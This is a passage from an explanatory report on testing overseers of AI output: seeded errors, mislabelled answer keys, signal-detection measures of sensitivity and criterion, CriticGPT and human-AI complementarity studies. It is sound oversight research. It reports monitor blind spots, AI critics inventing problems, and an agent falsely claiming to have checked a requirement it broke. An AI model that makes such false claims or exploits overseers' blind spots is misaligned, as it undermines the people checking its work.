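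Researchers can also compare generated errors with real ones directly. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers took 100 multiplication attempts in which a model had made a mistake and cut each one off just before the mistake. They had their error generator continue from there 10,000 times, and nearly all of the model's real mistakes turned up at least once. This method suits arithmetic, where two errors can be identical, but few errors in long prose would match exactly.

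Two results suggest that the differences matter. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes an AI critic that learned from artificial errors. The critic improved on familiar kinds of material but got worse on financial questions and on the output of a different kind of model, perhaps because it had learned quirks of the artificial errors. Wu and colleagues found that AI agents were least able to fix the planted bugs that an AI judge had rated most realistic. If the same is true of people, a test set full of unrealistic errors will make overseers look better than they are.

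The mix of planted errors also affects the measured catch rate. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of wrong calculations and 40% of omissions. On a test set seeded with equal numbers of each, the overseer catches 65%. If four in five natural errors are omissions, the rate in real use will be only 50%, even if every planted error is realistic. Testers can reweight the results if they know how common each type of error is, but Litvak notes that nobody knows this for psychology papers.

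### When the labels are wrong

Reference answers contain mistakes whatever their source. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), auditors found that a tax calculation program left out a rule stopping an amount from falling below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of 300 reference answers.

To see what such mistakes do to an overseer's score, take 2,000 yes-or-no items, 5% of which (100) have the wrong label, and an overseer who is right 95% of the time. Assume that the overseer's mistakes are independent of the labellers'. The overseer agrees with 1,805 of the 1,900 correct labels. On the 100 mislabelled items, the overseer agrees with the label only by being wrong too, which happens five times. That makes 1,810 agreements, or 90.5%. In general, if *a* is the overseer's accuracy and *e* is the share of wrong labels,

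agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The overseer and the labels disagree on 190 items, and on half of these it is the label that is wrong. A tester who knows *e* can work backwards to the true accuracy:

a = (agreement − e) / (1 − 2e).

This correction fails if the overseer and the labellers share a blind spot. They may have learned the same misconception, or the labellers may have used the same aid. The overseer is equally accurate in every row of this table:

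| Where the overseer's mistakes fall | Overseer is right | Overseer agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never on mislabelled items | 95% | 90% |
| Independently of the label errors | 95% | 90.5% |
| Only on mislabelled items | 95% | 100% |

A shared blind spot can even cause overseers to be ranked in the wrong order. An overseer who is wrong on all 100 mislabelled items and on 40 others is right only 93% of the time but agrees with 98% of the labels. That overseer would score higher than the independent overseer, who is right more often.

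Rechecking the items where overseers and labels disagree cannot find mistakes that they share. Comparing several judges has a similar limit. For AI models, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that a consistency test can show that shared errors exist without identifying which of the agreed claims are wrong. Checking only disputed items also leaves the overall error rate unknown, as *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) acknowledges about its own corrections to a set of questions on long documents.

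A better audit includes items that nobody has questioned. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes one for database queries. Experts checked all 73 reference queries that the researchers suspected, along with 80 others chosen at random. Half of those 80 came from questions where the automatic check had never rejected a model's answer. The experts didn't know which group a query came from. They had to run each query, not just read it, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on the original labeller's reasoning.

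Auditors also need to record what kind of fault they find. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists distinguished between faulty questions or reference solutions, correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, and real mistakes by the model. They repaired some of the faulty questions, for instance by adding a missing condition, and excluded those they could not repair.

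### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

All these methods test overseers on tasks where somebody can find the answer. Bowman and colleagues hope to extrapolate from these to tasks where nobody can. If non-experts can use an oversight method successfully on the first attempt, without expert feedback, on many kinds of task and with increasingly capable models, people have some reason to trust it where no experts exist. The extrapolation could fail because whatever makes a task uncheckable may also make it hard to oversee.

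One way to test the extrapolation is to treat some checkable tasks as uncheckable until the end. Carro and colleagues tried a modest version of this. After people had read a debate on one question, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they were asked a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the benefit carries over even to a related question.

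Testers can also widen the capability gap between the overseer and the system step by step and measure how accuracy changes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments with four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. A good score at one gap therefore doesn't guarantee a good score at a larger one, and testers need to know how steeply scores fall.

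Experts who don't know the right answer to a question can sometimes still rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses labels of this kind. Suppose each question has five options, and experts rule out one of the four wrong ones at random. An overseer who answers wrongly will then pick the ruled-out option a quarter of the time, so if this happens on 5% of questions, the overseer is wrong on about 20%. The estimate will be too low if experts tend to rule out obviously wrong options, because overseers rarely choose those.

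Another approach is to break an uncheckable claim into steps that a person can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these are at most 10% and 5%, a false claim survives one check at most 15% of the time and three checks at most about 0.3% of the time, as long as the same limits hold at each check regardless of the results of the others. A blind spot that affects all three checks would break that condition. Testers can measure both rates with seeded errors, but they have to use steps like those in the uncheckable task, written by a system as persuasive as the one people will oversee.

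## Scoring how well an overseer catches errors

The percentage of outputs an overseer judges correctly is a misleading measure of how well they catch errors when flaws are rare, because an overseer can score high by approving everything unread. If 1% of outputs are flawed, approving everything scores 99%, while an overseer who catches 60% of the flawed outputs and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones scores only 89.7%.

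Testers score flawed and sound items separately. Objecting to a flawed item is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Objecting to a sound item is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance. The hit rate is the share of flawed items the overseer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for sound items. Testers can measure both rates on a set with a far higher share of flawed items than real work contains, then work out what those rates would imply at the real error rate.

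Take an invented test with 50 flawed outputs and 200 sound ones. An overseer judges one such set alone and another, equally hard, with an aid:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs caught | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged | 20 of 200 (10%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Correct overall | 84% | 76% |

The aid raised the overseer's hit rate but lowered their accuracy. Neither figure shows whether the overseer became better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

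### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists and radar engineers use signal detection theory to separate a detector's ability from its readiness to raise an alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to how human overseers detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. To test for unfairness, the tester first has to choose a standard of fairness, since that determines which outputs count as flawed.

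The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer an impression of how wrong it looks. Flawed outputs look worse on average, but some look fine, and some sound outputs look odd. The overseer objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. If the impressions of flawed and sound outputs each follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same spread, the hit rate and false-alarm rate are enough to work out how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies:

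d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. An overseer with a d' of 0 flags sound outputs as often as flawed ones. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the overseer needs a lot of evidence before objecting and negative when the overseer objects readily.

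Without the aid, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d' of about 1.53 and a c of about 0.51. With the aid, d' is about 1.52 and c is about −0.08. The aid made the overseer more willing to object, but no better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. The tester could have achieved nearly the same result by asking the unaided overseer to be more suspicious. At a d' of 1.53, an overseer who lowers the threshold enough to catch 40 of the flawed outputs will wrongly flag about 49 of the sound ones.

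The extra false alarms matter more when flaws are rare. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are flawed, the unaided overseer would catch 60 flawed outputs and wrongly flag 990 sound ones, so about 5.7% of the flags would be right. With the aid, the overseer would catch 80 and wrongly flag 2,475, so only about 3.1% would be right. Rates this low have had consequences in practice. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) recounts how the project behind curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, permanently ended its rewards for security bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

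Experiments with people have also found aids that shift the criterion without detectably changing sensitivity. In Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Compared with working alone, recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34, so people needed less evidence before saying that the theme was present. Neither sensitivity nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups. A tool that let people explore the evidence but made no recommendation did not significantly change the criterion. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion. Because people judged whether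 a theme was present, not whether an AI had made a mistake, the result does not show that recommendations make overseers more willing to object.

A low d' does not always mean that the overseer is inattentive, because the aid may have left out the evidence of an error. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the signs of a problem are available to the person in time and whether the person can notice them.

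The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Peh and colleagues describe a standard remedy, the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flawed items, and does the same for false alarms and sound items. After the correction, an overseer who catches all 10 errors in one test has a hit rate of 95.5%, and one who catches all 50 in another has a hit rate of 99.0%. If their false-alarm rates are equal, the second overseer's d' is about 0.64 higher, only because the second test contained more errors. Testers should therefore compare perfect scores only between tests of the same size.

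The assumption that both curves have the same spread may also be wrong, in which case d' will change somewhat as the threshold moves. Testers can check this by collecting confidence ratings, because each confidence level works like a separate threshold.

### The best criterion for given costs

Whether the extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the invented test, the aid prevented 10 misses and added 30 false alarms, so it was worth using if a miss was more than three times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, it would prevent 20 misses in 10,000 outputs and add 1,485 false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 74 times as bad as a false alarm for the aid to be worth using.

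There is also a formula for the best threshold. Let β be how many times likelier an impression is to come from a flawed output than from a sound one. If *p* is the base rate, the overseer should object whenever this ratio exceeds

β* = (1 − p)/p × (value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss).

Dividing the natural logarithm of β* by d' gives the best criterion, as Douer and Meyer (2018) show in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Suppose that d' is 1.52 and that catching a flaw instead of missing it is worth 20 times as much as accepting a sound output instead of flagging it:

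| Base rate | Best c | Flawed outputs caught | Sound outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.06 | 97% | 62% |
| 1% | 1.05 | 39% | 3.5% |

At the lower base rate, even an overseer who makes the best possible use of this skill misses about six in ten flaws. Changing the threshold can only trade misses for false alarms, so the overseer would need higher sensitivity to reduce both.

An aid complicates the calculation because its verdict is also evidence. Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) models the person and the aid as two detectors whose information the person combines. Suppose 20% of outputs are flawed, and an aid flags 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. A flagged output then has a 67% chance of being flawed, and an unflagged one about 5%. The person should therefore need less further evidence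 to object to a flagged output and more to object to an unflagged one.

A single value of c for all items hides this difference, so an overseer who sensibly adjusts to the aid's verdicts could appear merely readier to object. Testers can look for the adjustment by calculating the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately for the outputs the aid flagged and those it passed.

If a person and an aid have independent information, and the aid passes on the full strength of its evidence, the highest d' they can reach together is the square root of (person's d')² + (aid's d')². In this example, the person's d' is 1.53 and the aid's is 2.12, so together they could in theory reach 2.62. The maximum is usually lower if the aid gives only a yes-or-no verdict, because some of its information is lost.

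### How many seeded errors a test needs

An overseer who catches every seeded error may still miss some real ones. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching *n* independent errors in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 5% and 59 errors, that chance is just under 5%. A tester who plants 59 errors and sees no miss can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 5%. Stronger claims need many more errors:

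| Upper limit on the miss rate | Seeded errors needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the overseer misses no errors, the upper limit on the miss rate is, as a rule of thumb, about 3 divided by the number of errors. A single miss makes the test considerably longer. To show a miss rate below 5%, the overseer would then have to catch 92 errors out of 93. Peh and colleagues use the same calculation to set an upper limit on how often someone could pass a test item by copying an AI's answer.

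Testers seed errors because natural ones can be rare. If 1% of outputs are flawed, a tester would have to check about 5,900 to find 59 flawed ones. The result applies only to errors like those in the test, so someone who catches 59 versions of the same arithmetic slip may still miss most omissions.

Comparing two conditions also takes more items than a tester might expect. In the invented test, the margin of error is about ±0.4 for each value of d' and about ±0.6 for the difference between them. The aid could therefore have increased d' by nearly 0.6 without a detectable difference in the test, which is enough to raise the unaided overseer's hit rate from 60% to 80% with no additional false alarms. Similar scores on 250 items are thus weak evidence that an aid doesn't affect sensitivity.

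### Agreement between raters and variety of tasks

When overseers write their objections in their own words, someone has to decide whether each comment identifies the seeded error. Two raters should score a sample independently, and the tester can then measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. This correction is especially important when flaws are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 2 of 100 items, but never the same ones. They agree on 96 items, but they would agree on about 96.1 by chance alone, so kappa is slightly below 0.

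Raters agree more easily when they are checking for a known error. When McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to rate reviews of code, the contractors agreed more about whether a review mentioned a particular bug than about whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two reviews was better overall, especially when they had no description of a known bug.

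Kappa does not show how much an overseer's score depends on the tasks they happened to get. Generalisability theory, which Peh and colleagues apply to tests of people using AI, splits the variation in scores into parts. Some of it comes from real differences between people. The rest includes people doing better on some tasks than others, raters treating people differently, and unexplained variation. The dependability of a ranking of overseers, from 0 to 1, is

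person variance / (person variance + person-by-task variance / tasks + person-by-rater variance / raters + remaining variance / (tasks × raters)).

For example, if these variances are 1, 4, 0.2 and 2, dependability is 0.48 with five tasks and two raters. Using ten raters raises it only to 0.54, but keeping two raters and using 25 tasks raises it to 0.77.

Person-by-task variation has a large share in the invented numbers because research on practical tests has found it to be large. Peh and colleagues cite work from 1993 showing that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get. A live aid adds more variation, since the same model can give different answers to the same input and each overseer usually sees only one of them. Ten errors in one long report also provide less information than ten errors in separate reports, because an overseer who misunderstands the report may miss several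 of them for the same reason.

### OpenAI's critics for code

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested aided overseers on realistic work at OpenAI. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write comments on Python code from ChatGPT. Contractors reviewed the same kind of code, either alone or starting from the critic's comments, which they could edit, delete or add to. The contractors came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

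The code contained inserted bugs or natural ones. Contractors compared four reviews of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each review from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it complained about trivial or non-existent problems.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they did not know some of the Python libraries.

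However, critics that found more bugs also tended to report more that didn't exist. In one sample, ChatGPT had written a program that was supposed to open files only from a directory called "/safedir", but the program checked only whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT correctly warned that someone could get around the check by giving another directory a similar name. But it also exaggerated lesser issues, treating the program's use of read-only mode as a possible source of vulnerabilities.

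McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate reviews for each piece of code and choosing among them using a quality score plus an adjustable bonus for length. A larger bonus produced more complete reviews with more false or trivial complaints, much as a lower criterion produces more hits and more false alarms. Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone could at any setting. On natural bugs, their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented problems, though still more than the reviews of contractors working alone.

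The main results can't be used to calculate d', because both sets consisted of code with known bugs. Calculating d' requires knowing how often overseers reject sound programs, which is different from how often they invent a second problem in a faulty one.

McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw its comment agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Other contractors, who rated such answers without seeing any comments, marked them down as severely only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably exposed some real mistakes, but the 24% covers only answers it had picked out as faulty, and reading a criticism may have made contractors more likely to object.

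In a smaller experiment, a general readiness to object could not raise contractors' scores, because they had to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem. One solution had passed its tests and the other had failed, and contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Comments from an early critic did not significantly change their scores. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic had too little computing power for the task, because they had generated many solutions to each problem but only one critique of each solution.

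### What later work found

In a later experiment with people, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who started from an automated review found no more of the planted problems than developers who reviewed the code by hand. They found almost none beyond those in the automated review. Similarly, the contractors who worked with CriticGPT often deleted its comments but less often added their own. If people mostly edit what the aid gives them, their hit rate depends largely on the aid's. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that automated reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

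Later tests of AI reviewers have focused more on false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that language models reviewing chip designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. The models had initially looked better because artificial bugs hid some of their misses. Asking the models to give their reasoning before their verdict improved results more than any other change.

Some apparent false alarms come from mistakes in the answer key. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often reject correct programs. It calls these rejections "false negatives" because it counts acceptance as the positive result, so readers comparing studies need to check which convention each one uses. Sabry (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, re-examined a related result by Jin and Chen and found that their published checking code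 never ran the tests in one benchmark. With the original scoring, Sabry's AI reviewers appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code. With corrected labels, they rejected 5.9%, compared with 3.7% when they gave only a verdict. In 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, asking for explanations and fixes would add about two false alarms and produce about nine working repairs.

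Running an AI reviewer several times and pooling its objections can also raise the hit rate. But pooling never removes an objection, so the false-positive rate can only stay the same or rise. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) therefore gives the false-positive rate beside every figure for bugs found. It reports diminishing returns from repeated runs, but it doesn't report a point at which further runs stopped finding new bugs.

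### When the overseer sees an account of the work

An AI agent often describes how it reached its answer, and this description can also affect the overseer's criterion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied such descriptions in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*. They had five language models act as overseers and judge restaurant recommendations on 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the overseers could always see a customer review that revealed the problem.

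The accounts ranged from nothing at all to a long list of checks, which for a faulty recommendation included a false claim to have verified the very requirement it broke. One might expect such claims to lull an overseer into accepting bad work. Instead, the models went on catching nearly every error but rejected more of the correct recommendations. When the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the average results were:

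| Account of the work | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Long, with a claim to have checked everything | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The long account lowered accuracy by shifting the models' criterion towards rejection. From accuracy alone, a reader could mistake this shift for a reduced ability to tell good recommendations from bad. With equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, the long account would be worth its extra false alarms only if a miss were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

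The higher d' in the second row is not good evidence of greater skill, because the models caught every error and the value depends on the correction used for a hit rate of 1. The errors were also easy to find, so the experiment does not show whether a subtler one could go unnoticed in a long account.

The shift varied greatly between models. Qwen3-Next rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the longest one, while two Claude models changed much less. Stating which restaurant each customer review described cut the odds of a wrong rejection to about a third. Even then, three of the five models rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew more detailed.

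Chen, Zheng and colleagues did not test any people on these tasks, so they have not shown that detailed accounts make human overseers more suspicious. Benk and Miller's experiment shows that an AI's recommendations can shift people's criterion, but their participants saw no account of the AI's work. A long list of completed checks might instead make people less suspicious, because they assume they no longer need to check anything themselves. A tester could find out by giving human overseers the same outputs with and without the account and comparing d' and c.

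## Comparing the aided overseer with the person alone and the AI alone

Testing people with and without an aid shows whether the aid improves their judgements, but not whether the AI would have done just as well without them. To find that out, a tester also needs to score the AI working alone.

### Three scores on the same cases

All three scores should come from the same cases, because a group that happens to get easier cases will look better than it is. The tester should randomly assign people to work with or without the aid, since people who choose to use it may differ in skill or effort from people who don't. Nobody should judge the same case twice, because they might remember the case and the aid's output.

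With 200 cases, four randomly formed groups of overseers are enough to meet these conditions:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cases 1–100 alone | Cases 101–200 with the aid |
| 2 | Cases 101–200 alone | Cases 1–100 with the aid |
| 3 | Cases 1–100 with the aid | Cases 101–200 alone |
| 4 | Cases 101–200 with the aid | Cases 1–100 alone |

The AI judges all 200 cases, so every case gets all three scores. Half the overseers start with the aid and half without it, which stops practice or tiredness from favouring one condition. But people who start with the aid may learn its way of checking and keep using it when they work alone. A tester who expects this should have each person work in only one condition, which requires more people.

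*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data in which 667 people always answered questions alone before answering others with an AI. Practice could therefore have explained the improvement, so Riedl and Weidmann used 3,056 further answers to check that it did not.

To score the AI alone, the tester needs its verdict on each case. If the aid produces only quotations or criticisms, the tester can prompt the same model for a verdict. The model's verdict may vary between runs, so the tester should prompt it more than once per case.

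A tester can make part of this comparison on oversight already in use by choosing at random, for each case, whether the person sees the aid's recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge decided whether to release a defendant without a deposit or require cash bail. In about half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw a recommendation from a formula that scores the defendant's risk of missing court or committing a crime.

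When the judge requires cash bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done if released without it. Similarly, when an overseer of AI rejects a software change, the change never runs, so nobody finds out what it would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment makes it possible to compare the two error rates despite these missing outcomes.

Suppose overseers review 1,000 changes without an aid and 1,000 with one:

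| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 780 |
| Approved but later found faulty | 60 | 30 |
| Approved and sound | 740 | 750 |

Nobody knows how many of the rejected changes were sound. But because the changes were split at random, both sets should contain about the same number of sound changes, S. The unaided overseers wrongly rejected S − 740 of them and the aided overseers S − 750. The aid therefore prevented 30 misses and about 10 wrong rejections, whatever S is. This comparison works only if the aid affects the outcome through the overseer's decision alone, so it fails if overseers pass the aid's warnings on to programmers who then repair the code.

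The AI alone is harder to score in this way. It would have approved some changes that people rejected, and nobody knows how those would have turned out, so the tester can calculate only a range for its score. In the bail trial, the range was narrow enough to be useful. The formula's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following them in every case would have tended to produce worse decisions than the judge made with or without them.

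### What counts as complementarity

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity in terms of loss, a measure of how bad the errors are:

loss of the person with the AI < the smaller of (loss of the person alone, loss of the AI alone).

If every mistake is equally bad, the loss is the error rate. If some mistakes are much worse than others, the pair can achieve complementarity while making more mistakes than the AI alone. Suppose the AI alone makes 100 mistakes, 10 of them disastrous, and the pair makes 150, two of them disastrous. If a disaster is 100 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the AI's loss is 90 + 1,000 = 1,090 and the pair's is 148 + 200 = 348.

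An aided person can beat an unaided one just by copying a more accurate AI, so this is a weaker result than beating the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases. Their accuracy was 75% with traditional resources, 82% when they gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. Both kinds of assistance clearly helped, but the AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the AI and the aided clinicians was not statistically significant, but the trial gives no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's accuracy.

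If the law requires a person to decide, or if nobody is willing to let the AI act alone, the organisation needs to know only whether the aid improves that person's decisions, not whether the aided person outperforms the AI alone. This often applies to overseeing AI, because an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the system it reviews.

Small trials often cannot show whether complementarity exists. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares aided physicians with the AI alone. It estimates that the physicians' odds of being right were 1.24 times the AI's (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 3.44). If the AI were right in 80% of cases, that interval would mean the aided physicians were right in between 64% and 93% of cases.

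Ferrario and colleagues list further limits of complementarity as a standard. It is relative, so a poor overseer and a poor aid can meet it by doing less badly together than either does alone. People can establish it only once they know the right answers, and it may not last when the AI changes or the person learns. The definition also ignores how large the gain is and how much time and effort it takes. Finally, an overall gain can hide a loss for one group. A team that corrects 20 extra mistakes in English documents and adds 10 in Welsh ones achieves complementarity overall, but its Welsh readers are worse off.

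### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code, and every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different kinds of score on one scale, the paper used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

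| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
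| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better on average with the AI's help, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. It did worse on tasks that involved choosing between options, and oversight is mostly this kind of task because the overseer approves or rejects an output. The combination's gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the loss on choice tasks.

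Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference to how well the two did together. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong about it. If so, complementarity will be hardest to achieve where the overseen system and the aid are both more expert than the person.

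Results varied greatly between experiments, and the overall loss may depend on when the studies were done. Recchia and colleagues point out that it disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. There were also signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which people did better with AI than without it, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

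The typical experiment also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the usual experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice, the average g was +0.30 with this feedback and −0.31 without it. The positive figure is uncertain (interval −0.18 to 0.48), and no study had varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

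Feedback during practice may produce better overseers, but if they also get feedback during the test, their scores will overstate how well they do in a job where nobody tells them the right answer.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built a system of AI agents that searches for experiments with generative AI, reads them and pools the results. By October 2026, it had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

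The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most of the 451 experiments had not tested the AI alone. Leaving out unusual results reduced the loss to 0.20. Teams did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, but experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The agents could also have missed studies or misread them. In a check of 30 papers, a second AI from a different company found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but no independent human team has done a large audit. The agents included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest AI systems are probably missing.

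Conversation with an AI may work better than one-way advice. In the data Riedl and Weidmann analysed, people answered 55.5% of questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning correctly on their own. GPT-4o alone scored 71%, and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 39%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and talking to Llama by about 16, so each team did better than either of its members alone. People improved even on questions the AI could not answer alone.

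Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an experiment in which 1,621 people received advice and explanations from an AI but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. On average, people with the advice still did better than either people alone or the AI alone, but on one of the three tasks, a set of logic questions from a law school entrance test, that result no longer held when the analysis treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool. A tester who wants to generalise beyond the test cases has to allow for chance in the choice of both cases and people.

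People may have gained from conversation without catching the AI's mistakes, because rewording a question or asking it again can produce a better answer. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at working out what the AI knew got better responses from it. The people were also answering questions rather than reviewing finished work, and both models date from 2024.

### Hybridisation and assistance across nine sets of questions

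People and an AI can also complement each other without working together on any case. Hybridisation gives some cases to people and the rest to the AI, usually by sending people the cases on which the AI is least confident. Compared with using the AI for everything, the gain in accuracy is

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on those cases).

If people decide 10% of the cases and are right on 60% of them, where the AI would have been right on 40%, overall accuracy is two percentage points higher than if the AI decided every case. Giving people the cases where the AI has low confidence does not guarantee a gain, because people may be even less accurate on those cases.

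In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, hybridisation scored 1.6 points higher than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues tested whether the method also works on other tasks, using their 1,886 questions from nine sources. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It answered each question 20 times, and they used its most common answer. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions unaided, with three to five people answering each one. After dropping the set of factual questions that was too easy for the model, Xu and colleagues used 40% of the remaining items to decide which cases should go to people and tested the result on the other 952.

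| Method | Accuracy on 952 items |
|---|---|
| One unaided person | 43.5% |
| Majority of unaided people | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 68.9% |
| Best hybrid of people and GPT-5-mini | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four of the 952 test items. Xu and colleagues had calculated beforehand that they would need about 1,500 items to detect a gain as large as the one in fact-checking. With fewer items and a smaller effect, they had only about a 5% chance of a statistically significant result, so the experiment cannot distinguish a small gain from none.

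Even perfect routing would have raised the score to only about 78%, because people were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of items. Most of that possible gain was missed because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items should go to people. On 122 test items chosen because the AI's confidence was unusually low, the AI was right on 46 and the majority answer from unaided people was right on 43, so sending all of them to people would have lowered the score slightly. But at least one of the two was right on 65 of these items, so a better way of choosing between them could have added up to 19 correct answers to the AI's 46.

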